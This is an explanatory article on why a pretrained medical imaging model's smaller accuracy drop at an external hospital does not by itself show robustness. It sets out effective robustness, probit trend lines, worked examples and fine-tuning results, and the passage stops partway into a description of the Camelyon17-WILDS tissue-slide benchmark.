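# Effective robustness and internal accuracy in the external validation of pretrained medical imaging models

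## What a smaller drop at a new hospital can mean

External validation means testing a finished diagnostic model on patients from a hospital, scanner or period that supplied no training data for the task. A research group might train a neural network to recognise pneumonia on one hospital's chest X-rays, hold back some of those X-rays for a first test, and then run the unchanged network on X-rays from a hospital in another country. The second score is usually lower because scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations differ between hospitals. A network can also rely on features of the first hospital that predict the label there but are unrelated to the disease.

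Many developers now try to limit the drop in accuracy at a new hospital by pretraining. They first train the network on a large separate collection of images, such as everyday photographs or unlabelled medical scans, and then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on the smaller dataset for the medical task. Training from scratch instead starts from random weights and uses only the task's data. Large pretrained models meant for reuse across many tasks are called foundation models. A pretrained model often loses less accuracy at a new hospital than one trained from scratch, and researchers commonly take the smaller drop as evidence that pretraining made the model robust.

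A smaller drop at a new hospital does not by itself show that a pretrained model is more robust. Pretrained models also tend to score higher at the original hospital, and in general computer vision, a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data often closely follows its accuracy on familiar data, across hundreds of models. Where such a relation holds, the drop can shrink as internal accuracy rises, even if the relation stays the same. The smaller drop may therefore reflect added robustness, or it may be what any model with the same internal accuracy would show.

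### How much models lose

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) is a systematic review of peer-reviewed studies that tested deep-learning diagnostic algorithms on external data. A PubMed search covering January 2015 to April 2021 yielded 83 eligible studies with 86 algorithms. Seventy of the algorithms (81%) scored lower externally than internally, 42 (49%) lost at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 21 (24%) lost at least 0.10.

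*How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, Ridley's report for the trade site AuntMinnie, measures performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that an algorithm gives a random diseased case a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An algorithm that falls from 0.90 to 0.80 therefore misranks twice as many of these pairs. Ridley reports that 46.5% of the algorithms stayed within 0.05 of their internal AUROC and fewer than 5% gained 0.05 or more.

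These numbers come from studies of different diseases, body parts and types of scan, so Yu and colleagues could not pool them into one estimate. They also list publication bias among the limitations. Developers whose model did much worse at a second hospital have less reason to publish, so the true losses are probably larger, though it is unclear by how much. Yu and colleagues also advise caution about algorithms that score higher externally, since leakage between datasets or an unrepresentative external set can produce this result. The external datasets were significantly smaller than the development datasets, and Ridley notes that only three studies collected any of their data prospectively.

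None of the study characteristics that Yu and colleagues examined was associated with the size of the loss. Their review also leaves the question about pretraining open, because estimating the expected loss at a given internal accuracy requires testing many models on the same pair of datasets. The review covers 86 algorithms from 83 studies, and nearly every algorithm has its own disease and pair of datasets.

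A later and much smaller review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), also found a drop in accuracy. The median AUROC loss was about 0.03 across the six CT and MRI studies from 2022 to 2025 that met its criteria. The worst case was a detector of neck fractures on CT, whose specificity (the share of unbroken necks it correctly cleared) fell from 94% to 70%, while its sensitivity (the share of fractures it caught) barely changed, from 85% to 86%. The median deserves little weight because six studies are few and the review's main table has at least one error, listing prostate cancer as the target of a model for MRI of the nasopharynx. The review attributes smaller losses to training data from several centres, but it compares raw losses between studies without adjusting for how accurate each model was to begin with.

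### How pretraining gets the credit

The same reasoning appears in work on pretraining. A 2026 paper on skin lesions, *Transformer-Based Foundation Learning for Robust and Data-Efficient Skin Disease Imaging*, describes a pretrained model fine-tuned on one dataset and tested on two others. The model kept a higher accuracy and a more stable AUROC than its competitors, and the paper presents this as confirmation that large-scale pretraining helps. However, the pretraining used unlabelled images pooled from all the datasets in the study, so the external images may have differed less from the model's training data than the word "external" suggests.

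A study of eye photographs offers a cleaner comparison. In *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026) froze the weights of three pretrained networks and trained only a small classifier on top of each to detect diabetic retinopathy serious enough for referral. The training images came from an Indian eye hospital and the external ones from Brest in France. Internally the networks were nearly tied, with AUROCs between 0.980 and 0.985. In Brest, MedSigLIP, pretrained on medical images paired with text, scored 0.915, a drop of 0.070. EfficientNet-B0, pretrained on everyday photographs from ImageNet, scored 0.745, a drop of 0.236. RETFound, a model built for retinal images, scored 0.697, a drop of 0.286.

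The models performed about equally well on internal data, so internal performance can hardly explain such large differences between them in Brest. MedSigLIP did better there, but this may be partly because it received images with four times as many pixels, a confound that Poyrazer and colleagues acknowledge. All three networks were pretrained, so the experiment can help in choosing among pretrained networks but doesn't show how any of them would compare with a network trained from scratch.

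Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026) likewise compared pretrained models with one another in *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, using 816,183 chest X-rays from seven datasets. Their strongest starting point for adult X-rays at 512 × 512 pixels was DINOv3, a network pretrained on unlabelled web images, and it kept its advantage in tests across institutions. This result is useful for choosing a network, but it is also roughly what one would expect if external performance simply followed internal performance.

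### Measuring the drop, and what to expect of it

In machine learning, in-distribution (ID) performance is a model's score on held-out cases from the same source as the task's training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) performance is its score on cases from a different source, here usually an external hospital. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) uses ID for the source of the task's own training data, even when the model has seen other images during pretraining. Medical papers mostly use "internal performance" the same way.

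The usual summaries come from these two scores. The performance drop is a model's ID score minus its OOD score, and the retained fraction is its OOD score divided by its ID score. Both use only one model's scores, which makes them easy to report but hard to interpret.

Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate the difficulty with two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and the second scores 90% and 76%. Taori and colleagues would like to call the first more robust because it loses 5 points rather than 14, even though the second is slightly more accurate on the shifted test. They treat standard accuracy as a confounder because it influences accuracy on the shifted test. To account for it, they estimate the shifted score that a model with a given standard accuracy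 would ordinarily get, and measure robustness relative to that score.

The ordinary score comes from a set of comparison models. In the medical setting, these are trained only on the task's own data and evaluated on the same ID and OOD tests. If we plot their OOD accuracy against their ID accuracy and rescale both axes, they often fall close to a straight line, a finding known as accuracy on the line. This line is called the baseline line.

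The rescaling matters because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line in raw percentages would sooner or later run past the ceiling. Miller and colleagues use the probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, which is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution Φ. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. Near the ceiling it stretches the scale: the step from 98% to 99% is about nine times as long as the step from 70% to 71%. With slope *a* and offset *b*, the baseline line then gives an expected OOD accuracy for any ID accuracy *x*:

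$$\beta(x) = \Phi\left(a \cdot \Phi^{-1}(x) + b\right)$$

Taori and colleagues fitted their lines with the closely related logit transform, the logarithm of the odds.

Effective robustness is the distance between what a model *f* achieves and what the line leads one to expect:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{OOD}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{ID}(f))$$

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however large or small its drop. Taori and colleagues pair this with a second quantity, relative robustness, which compares a model *f′* that has received some treatment with the same model *f* without it:

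$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{OOD}(f') - \mathrm{OOD}(f)$$

If the treatment is pretraining, τ is the number of points by which the pretrained model outperforms its from-scratch counterpart at the new hospital.

### A worked example

Suppose the comparison models for some diagnostic task follow the line

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{OOD}) = 0.9 \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{ID}) - 0.2$$

For a model on the line with 90% ID accuracy, the probit of 0.90 is 1.282. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 1.153, and subtracting 0.2 leaves 0.953, which converts back to an OOD accuracy of Φ(0.953) = 83.0%. The first three rows of the table show the results of the same calculation for models on the line, and the last two show models above it.

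| Model | ID | OOD expected from the line | OOD achieved | Drop (points) | Retained fraction | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0% | 71.1% | 71.1% | 8.9 | 89% | 0 |
| B | 90.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 7.0 | 92% | 0 |
| C | 95.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 5.0 | 95% | 0 |
| D | 90.0% | 83.0% | 86.0% | 4.0 | 96% | +3.0 |
| E (model C, guessing half the time) | 72.5% | 63.2% | 70.0% | 2.5 | 97% | +6.8 |

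All three models fall on the same line, so none has any effective robustness. C looks the most robust if judged only by the drop, which shrinks from 8.9 points for A to 5.0 for C, and the retained fraction, which rises from 89% to 95%.

The drop in percentage points is smaller for model C than for model A because C's accuracy is closer to 100%, where a step on the probit scale is worth fewer percentage points. On the probit scale, the gap between ID and OOD accuracy widens a little, from 0.28 for A to 0.36 for C. The relative increase in errors also ranks the models in the opposite order. Model A makes 1.4 times as many mistakes at the new hospital as at the old one, and model C makes twice as many.

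The drop does not always shrink as internal accuracy rises along a line. With a slope of 0.5 and no offset on the probit scale, a model at 80% internal accuracy would lose 13.7 points and one at 90% would lose 16.1. A pretrained model could then show the larger drop even if its external accuracy were exactly what the line predicts. The direction of the bias depends on the line, and one or two models are not enough to determine it.

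Model D has the same internal accuracy as B. Its external accuracy is 86%, and the line predicts 83%, so its effective robustness is +3.0 points. If B is D's from-scratch counterpart, D's relative robustness is also +3.0 points.

Model E shows how a small drop can mislead. It takes model C and, on a two-way diagnosis with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, replaces half of its answers with coin flips. It has the smallest drop, the highest retained fraction and the highest effective robustness in the table, but it would be a worse choice for a hospital than model C, because its relative robustness against model C is −20 points. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing in random guesses always lifts a model above a line of this kind. Methods designed to improve robustness can show a similar pattern. Taori and colleagues tested image classifiers hardened against tiny malicious changes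 to the pixels, and on one test built from video frames these had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5. They therefore call an intervention useful only if both quantities are positive.

### Along the line or above it

Pretraining can produce a smaller drop in two ways. It can move a model along the line, as from B to C, by making it better at the task overall. The model learns more from the same labelled cases, so its internal accuracy rises, and its external accuracy rises as much as it would with any other method that reached the same internal accuracy. Pretraining can also lift a model above the line, as from B to D. In this case, the pretraining images contained variation that the task's own dataset lacked, and the model learned features that still work when the scanner or the patients change.

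Both can happen at once, and the definitions make it possible to separate the shares. For a pretrained model *f′* and its from-scratch counterpart *f*,

$$\tau(f') = \left[\beta(\mathrm{ID}(f')) - \beta(\mathrm{ID}(f))\right] + \left[\rho(f') - \rho(f)\right]$$

The first bracket is the gain along the line and the second is the gain above it. If pretraining raised model B to 95% ID and 92% OOD, it would gain 9 points at the new hospital, 7 along the line and 2 above it. In the retinopathy study, the three networks had almost equal internal scores, so the first bracket is close to zero for any pair of them. MedSigLIP's lead in Brest is therefore almost entirely a difference in effective robustness, even though no one has drawn the line for that task. Without the line, we don't know whether all three networks lie above it or all below it.

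A toy model from Miller and colleagues shows how each of these could come about. Each image is a list of *d* numbers. Diseased cases scatter around a point μ and healthy cases around −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. At the new hospital the signal μ is scaled by a factor α and pushed a distance *k* in some direction Δ, and the spread is scaled by γ. For a classifier that weighs the numbers with a fixed set of weights, the algebra gives

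$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{OOD}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{ID}) + \frac{k}{\gamma\sigma}\cos(\text{weights}, \Delta)$$

If Δ is random and the classifier is independent of it, the cosine is close to zero, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. All such classifiers then fall near one line with slope α/γ, whatever their accuracy. Pretraining data from elsewhere may contain information about Δ, for instance if they include images from scanners like the new hospital's. The cosine then need not be small, and the model can end up above the line.

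Real images are messier than this toy model, and Miller and colleagues do not claim otherwise. But the model shows that the effect of pretraining has to be tested for each task and each kind of pretraining data. They found cases of both kinds in general computer vision, and they also found some shifts with no usable line, including one between hospitals.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned web photographs. The YFCC models mostly appeared to lie above the line when ImageNet accuracy was the in-distribution (ID) score, but the ImageNet models mostly did when the ID score was accuracy on YFCC images. Most of the apparent advantage disappeared after controlling for both ID scores at once. A model can look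 robust because the ID test understates its accuracy on the kind of images it learned from. A pretrained medical model whose main training images came from outside the task's hospital could look robust for the same reason, so a position above the line is a reason to examine the pretraining data before calling the model robust.

### Why the difference matters

Knowing whether pretraining works along the line is most useful for prediction. If it does, a developer who knows the line can estimate a new model's external accuracy from its internal accuracy, and the model with the highest internal accuracy is the one to deploy. Miller and colleagues found that where one shift follows a line, related shifts often do too, so the line may also help predict accuracy at other hospitals. The fraction of internal accuracy that one model retains is a poor substitute for the line. Someone who has seen model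 C keep 95% of its accuracy might expect another pretrained model, with 80% internal accuracy on the same task, to reach about 76% externally, but the estimate from the line is 71%.

A gain above the line is less predictable from one hospital to the next. In the toy model, it depends on whether the pretraining data covered the direction in which the new hospital differs, and another hospital may differ in another direction. One good external result would then be weak evidence about the next, and developers would have to keep testing at each new hospital.

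The second issue is what to credit for the model's performance. If model C scores 90% at the new hospital because it scores 95% at home, a team could have got the same result by labelling more of its own cases or using a better network architecture. Miller and colleagues therefore ask that a technique said to improve robustness, as distinct from accuracy, produce models above the line. They also recommend that papers publish the scatter plot and both scores. Whether a model is more robust or just more accurate has financial consequences for a hospital deciding between licensing a foundation model and labelling cases for another year.

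Whether a smaller drop comes from higher internal accuracy or from effective robustness also affects what researchers should work on. When models follow a linear trend between internal and external accuracy, raising internal accuracy also raises external accuracy, but it doesn't shift the trend, so a team that wants to close the remaining gap has to try something else. Experiments by Miller and colleagues suggest that changing the architecture may not narrow this gap, while better pretraining data sometimes can. If that holds in medicine, the mix of hospitals and scanners in the pretraining data deserves more effort than the design of the network.

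A gain in accuracy along the line still helps patients as much as an equal gain above it. Miller and colleagues say explicitly that raising ID performance is a valid way to raise OOD performance. Model C correctly diagnoses 90 of every 100 patients at the new hospital, compared with 83 for model B. A hospital that chose between C and D on effective robustness alone would pick D and misdiagnose four more patients in every hundred than with C.

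## Pretrained models on the general-vision trend line

Researchers first noticed the trend line in 2018 and 2019, when Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the standard image-classification benchmarks CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), copying the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Existing classifiers scored well below their old results on the new images, but when the new scores were plotted against the old ones, they fell almost exactly on a line.

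Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, report a fitted line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on its rebuilt version, ImageNet-V2. On logit axes, the line has a slope of 0.92 and an offset of −0.49. A classifier with 75% accuracy on ImageNet should get about 63% on ImageNet-V2, and one with 85% should get about 75%. The drop is 12 points for the first classifier and 10 for the second, even though both are on the line.

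Taori and colleagues extended the comparison to 204 ImageNet models and several other shifted test sets. Only a handful of the models had any effective robustness. According to Andreassen and colleagues, the main outliers that were also accurate on ImageNet had all been trained on more data than the usual ImageNet training set. Several were trained on a billion Instagram images, and one on 300 million images from Google's internal JFT dataset. Most models pretrained on extra data still had no effective robustness.

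CLIP, a network that learns to match images with their captions, seemed to change this in early 2021. It can classify an image zero-shot, meaning without any training on the task, by comparing the image with a written description of each class. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that zero-shot CLIP models shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. This left open whether the gain came from the captions, the larger and more varied data, or the absence of training on ImageNet.

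### One training source, two tests

Miller and colleagues asked how far the trend line extends beyond careful replications. Older theory gave little reason to expect such a line, because it only bounds the difference between ID and OOD accuracy by a measure of the distance between the two sources. Two models with the same ID accuracy could therefore still differ widely in OOD accuracy.

They independently trained many models on one source, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks, varying the architecture, random seed, optimisation method and amount of training data. They then scored each model on held-out images from that source and on images from a different one, and plotted the two scores against each other on probit axes. The experiments included more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 test evaluations.

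The table lists some of the fits. R² is the share of the variation in the models' rescaled OOD scores that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

| Training source | Second test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same ten classes with pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
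| FMoW-WILDS, satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, wildlife photos, models pretrained on ImageNet | Photos from cameras absent from training | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, models trained from scratch | Photos from cameras absent from training | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or training it on 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images moved it along the same trend line. Ridge regression on raw pixels followed the same line as deep networks. If a medical task behaves this way, labelling more cases from the same hospital will raise external accuracy only by the amount the line predicts.

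Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for shifts such as the one from CIFAR-10 to its rebuilt test set, any model trained in the standard way on the source data should have OOD accuracy within one percentage point of the line. They describe their experiments as evidence for this, not proof.

A high R² does not guarantee such precision for a different set of models. When Shi and colleagues fitted a line to 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or mixtures of the two, R² on CIFAR-10.2 was 0.981, but the line's predictions were still off by 2.2 points on average. R² was high partly because the models covered a wide range of accuracies. An apparent effective robustness of two or three points can therefore be ordinary scatter, even when the line seems to fit very well.

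Some shifts had no usable trend line, including tissue slides from an unseen hospital. The correlation also largely disappeared in an early version of the wildlife dataset, which randomly assigned photos from each training camera to the training set or the ID test. Camera traps shoot in bursts, so nearly identical frames ended up in both sets. The fine-tuned models bunched together at high ID scores while their OOD scores varied widely. Splitting the photos by date made the correlation much clearer. A medical dataset has the same problem if images from one patient appear in both the training set and the internal test.

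### Where the pretrained models fell

Miller and colleagues also fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on three of these tasks and compared them with networks trained from scratch. The pretrained networks scored higher on both tests in all three tasks. On CIFAR-10 and satellite images they stayed on the from-scratch line, so pretraining made them more accurate but not effectively robust.

On the wildlife photos, the fine-tuned networks followed a separate line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that this has to do with viewpoint. ImageNet contains natural scenes from many angles, while each training camera watches one spot from a fixed position, so a network that has already learned to ignore the angle may cope better with a camera in a new place. This would help little with satellite images, which are all taken from straight above. Miller and colleagues did not test the conjecture, but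 it fits another of their results. A classifier on top of CLIP's frozen features was above the line on CIFAR-10 and close to it on satellite images, which they think is because CIFAR-10's objects appear in web photographs much more often than satellite scenes do.

On the wildlife photos, networks fine-tuned with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, seemed to have higher effective robustness than those fine-tuned without it. But the best models on both tests were fine-tuned without weight decay, so choosing training settings by effective robustness would have produced a worse model.

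The ten CIFAR-10 classes correspond to groups of ImageNet classes, so an ImageNet network can label CIFAR-10 pictures without fine-tuning (zero-shot) if its choices are limited to those groups. If a drop arises only because training favours patterns peculiar to the original dataset, a model that never saw that dataset should score equally on both tests. The zero-shot ImageNet models had a smaller drop than the fine-tuned ones but still did worse on the rebuilt test. Miller and colleagues infer that the drop comes partly from training on the original data and partly from the new pictures being harder for current methods, although people score about the same on both sets.

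Extra data did not always help. Miller and colleagues tested a model trained on additional unlabelled images from the much larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from, and it fell exactly on the CIFAR-10 line. Its developers had filtered those images with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which may have removed the variety that could have lifted the model above the line.

### Why a line appears, and how pretraining data can break it

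The two-hospital toy model from the previous section gives one explanation. Its formula for OOD accuracy takes a few steps to derive, and Theorem 1 in *Accuracy on the Line* then bounds how far a classifier can deviate from the line.

A linear classifier multiplies each of the *d* numbers in an image by a weight, adds up the products and calls the case diseased if the sum is positive. Let *w* be the list of weights and ‖*w*‖ its length. For a diseased case at the original hospital the sum follows a normal distribution with mean *w*·μ and standard deviation σ‖*w*‖, so the chance that it is positive is Φ(*w*·μ / σ‖*w*‖). Healthy cases are the mirror image and give the same figure. Applying the probit transform removes the Φ:

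$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{ID}) = \frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert}$$

At the new hospital, the diseased cases are centred at αμ + *k*Δ, where Δ is a unit vector, and the spread is γσ. Substituting these into the same formula gives the equation from the previous section, which adds *k*/(γσ) times the cosine of the angle between the weights and Δ to a straight line with slope α/γ.

The theorem bounds that cosine. When Δ is random and independent of the classifier, the cosine behaves like a single coordinate of a random unit vector, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

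$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{OOD}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{ID})\right| \le \frac{k}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

The bound on deviation from the line is inversely proportional to the square root of the dimension. Miller and colleagues simulated a case with *d* = 100,000, α = 0.7, *k* = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ of about 0.032, for which the bound at δ = 0.05 is 0.14 on the probit scale. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy should get 81.5% at the new hospital, and the bound gives a range of 77.7% to 84.9%. With only 1,000 dimensions and the other values unchanged, the range would be 32% to 99%.

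Pretraining can break the assumption that the classifier is independent of Δ. To show this, Miller and colleagues added a third source of data, centred at the new hospital's centre plus another random shift, so its cases carried information about Δ. Adding 50 or 100 of these cases to the training set raised OOD accuracy and lowered ID accuracy, and the models trained with each amount fell roughly on a separate line. The wildlife photo results were similar, except that the pretrained networks gained accuracy on both tests.

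The theorem also requires the shift to preserve the shape of the noise. If pixel values vary by different amounts in different directions, adding equal noise in every direction breaks the linear trend, because some classifiers rely more on the low-variance directions and lose more accuracy. When Miller and colleagues added equal noise in every direction to the CIFAR-10 test images, R² was 0.44, compared with 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. A new scanner with differently structured noise could plausibly disturb the trend in the same way, though they did not test scanners.

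The theorem covers only linear classifiers with two classes and does not explain the offsets in real fits. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests followed the predicted line in the simulation, even though the theorem does not apply to them.

Mania and Sra offered another explanation for the line, based on the similarity between models. If the less accurate of any two models is rarely right where the more accurate one is wrong, and the shift does not change this pattern much, the accuracies have to fall close to a line. It is as if the images had a single order of difficulty for all models, and a better model got further along it. Andreassen and colleagues found that models with high effective robustness don't fit this pattern. About 4.8% of ImageNet's test images were misclassified by every standard model in their comparison, but a network pretrained on JFT, at its most robust stage,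 got 10% of those right.

### Effective robustness fades during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every training epoch in networks pretrained on JFT and fine-tuned on ImageNet, and in others pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Effective robustness rose at first, peaked partway through fine-tuning and then declined as the networks converged. Networks trained from random weights never had significant effective robustness. The peak was higher for larger networks and for larger and more varied pretraining data.

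ID and OOD accuracy were both still rising during fine-tuning while effective robustness fell, so the network with the highest effective robustness was not the best one to use. By the end of fine-tuning, the JFT-pretrained networks were back on the trend line for ImageNet-V2. One of them kept some of its advantage on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, so how much remains depends on the shift as well as the model.

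Andreassen and colleagues tried to stop the decline, without success. They suspected that a network loses its robustness as fine-tuning makes it forget its original task. When they fine-tuned an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10 until it reached 92% accuracy, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images back into the training kept ImageNet accuracy at 63% but did not improve effective robustness. Keeping the original ImageNet class labels during fine-tuning did not help either. Training on the hardest examples raised effective robustness but lowered final accuracy.

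Training only the last layer did not prevent the loss of effective robustness in their experiments. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), which compared 89 models on images with stronger and weaker misleading cues, likewise found that CLIP's effective robustness dropped significantly after a final layer was trained on ImageNet. *Accuracy on the Line* reports an exception on CIFAR-10, where CLIP with a newly trained final layer was above the trend line.

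These results matter for medical models because teams usually introduce a hospital's labelled cases during fine-tuning. A foundation model pretrained on scans from many hospitals may lose much of the benefit when a team trains it to convergence on cases from one. The wildlife photo results show that this loss is not inevitable, so a pretrained network's published robustness is not enough to predict how it will behave after fine-tuning.

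### Which internal test counts

When models learned from different data, the choice of ID test can itself create apparent effective robustness, as the earlier comparison of ImageNet and YFCC models showed. The remedy that Shi and colleagues propose is to use one ID test for each training source. With accuracies *x* and *y* on two such tests, the baseline becomes a plane instead of a line:

$$\beta(x, y) = \mathrm{logit}^{-1}\left(a_1\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + a_2\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\right)$$

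$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{OOD}(f) - \beta\left(\mathrm{ID}_1(f), \mathrm{ID}_2(f)\right)$$

Least-squares regression gives *a*₁, *a*₂ and *b*. To get models spread across the plane, Shi and colleagues trained on each source separately and on mixtures of the two in different proportions. They made test sets for the caption datasets YFCC and LAION, which have no class labels, by matching captions to ImageNet class names.

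The plane predicted out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy much better than the line for some shifts. Among 107 models trained on ImageNet, LAION or both, the R² for ImageNet-R, which contains shifted versions of ImageNet classes, was 0.216 with the line and 0.982 with the plane. The table shows average effective robustness over four shifted test sets, in percentage points. The last two rows show models that were not used to fit the plane.

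| Models | With the ImageNet test only | With both ID tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on YFCC captions | +2.6 | +0.8 |
| Trained on LAION captions | +6.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenCLIP, pretrained on LAION by another group | +22.6 | +1.3 |
| LAION-pretrained, fine-tuned with weight averaging | +8.3 | +4.7 |

The zero-shot result from *Accuracy on the Line* also shrank. ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of +3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2 when only the CIFAR-10 test set counted as in-distribution, and +0.6 points when an ImageNet test set was included too. Much of the apparent benefit of not training on CIFAR-10 was therefore ordinary accuracy gained by training on different images.

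A few gains remained after the correction. OpenCLIP still gained 7.5 points on ImageNet-R, and averaging a pretrained network's weights with those of its fine-tuned version still gained 10.2 points on a collection of sketches. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about weight averaging because it is unclear what the training distribution of an averaged network is.

Whether to control for accuracy on both ID tests depends on the question. A study of whether CLIP's training method produces unusually robust features should control for both, and zero-shot models generally show no gain when it does. A hospital choosing between a pretrained model and one trained only on its own cases may care less about this control, because the broader training data are a large part of what the pretrained model offers. The single line fitted to from-scratch models still measures that benefit, but it cannot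 show whether the benefit comes from the training method or simply from having learned from other images.

The method is also hard to apply in medicine. It requires knowing what every model trained on, which rules out models with private training data. For a network pretrained on unlabelled scans, someone would have to label a held-out sample of those scans for the diagnostic task. Shi and colleagues assume that the training sources are closer to one another than to the OOD test set, which is doubtful for a collection that mixes X-rays with web photographs.

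### Larger and newer models

Later work has mostly qualified the view that CLIP is robust. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) measured effective robustness separately for ten visual factors. CLIP models did better than other ImageNet models on six of them but worse when objects appeared in unusual poses or only partly in view. The results also depended on the training data. Models trained on LAION were more robust to changes in shape, while those trained on WIT, another caption dataset, were more robust to changes in background and pose. A model with high overall robustness can therefore still be weak on the one factor that differs at a new site.

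Increasing a model's size does not by itself seem to raise it above the trend line. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of gradually increasing image changes, compared DeiT3 networks with different numbers of parameters and found that the larger ones lost less accuracy. It then computed the partial correlation between size and OOD accuracy, which measures how closely the two are related among models with the same ID accuracy. Based on this analysis, it attributes the improvement to higher ID accuracy rather than to the additional parameters.

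*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven ways of fine-tuning across six kinds of training images. Training only a final layer gave the lowest OOD accuracy, 61% on average, and fine-tuning the whole network gave the highest, 73%. The other methods were close to one another. These are raw accuracies, so full fine-tuning may have scored highest because it was more accurate overall. They do not contradict the finding that fine-tuning erodes effective robustness, because the fine-tuned networks also had better OOD accuracy in the experiments behind that finding.

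The 2026 comparisons also measure accuracy under shift, not distance from the trend line. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that SigLIP2, a newer image-and-text model, held up better than CLIP in nearly all of its tests, and suggests that more diverse training data may be the reason. A version of CLIP designed for robustness did worse than the original on some sets of difficult images. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that one kind of blur cut zero-shot ImageNet accuracy by 9.4%. Neither paper shows whether large pretrained models lie above the line. Showing that would require a fitted baseline and, following Shi and colleagues, an ID test for each training source.

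Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* that a drop in accuracy doesn't show how many individual answers changed. When a model is tested on clean and altered versions of the same images, the drop equals the share of images that went from right to wrong minus the share that went from wrong to right. A model that loses 20 images in 100 and gains 15 has the same drop as one that loses 5 and gains none, although the first model's answers are far less stable. External validation rarely allows this comparison because the new hospital has different patients, but a laboratory that scans the same slides on two machines could make it.

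In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) found that pretraining helped when models failed because the new images were unlike anything in their training data, but not when they failed because the training data had taught them a misleading cue. By this rule of thumb, if most of the tumour images at the training hospital came from one scanner and a network learned to recognise the scanner, a pretrained network fine-tuned on the same images would probably do the same. They also found that fine-tuning on a very small dataset without such a bias can produce a more robust model than fine-tuning on a large and varied one that has it.

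## Tumour detection in tissue from an unseen hospital

Miller and colleagues tested only one medical shift, and it was one of the few where they found no usable trend line. The task is to find tumour in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. The dataset, Camelyon17-WILDS, is one of ten datasets with real-world shifts in the benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) introduced in *WILDS*. It has two held-out hospitals instead of one, and several groups have trained many models on it, so their results show in some detail how internal accuracy can fail to predict external accuracy.

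### Five hospitals and fifty slides

Camelyon17-WILDS contains 50 digitised slides of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients, ten from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands. Pathologists outlined the tumour on every slide by hand. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into overlapping patches of 96 × 96 pixels, each about a tenth of a millimetre across. A model has to predict whether the central 32 × 32 pixels of a patch contain any tumour. Half of the patches in each part of the dataset do, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

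| Part of the dataset | Source | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three hospitals | 30 | 302,436 |
| ID validation | The same slides as the training set | 30 | 33,560 |
| OOD validation | A fourth hospital ("validation hospital") | 10 | 34,904 |
| OOD test | A fifth hospital ("test hospital") | 10 | 85,054 |

Laboratories stain tissue with dyes before scanning it, and the colours vary with the laboratory's protocol. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that found staining to be the main difference between hospitals in similar datasets, though scanners and patients can differ too. They chose the fifth hospital for the test because its patches looked the most distinctive.

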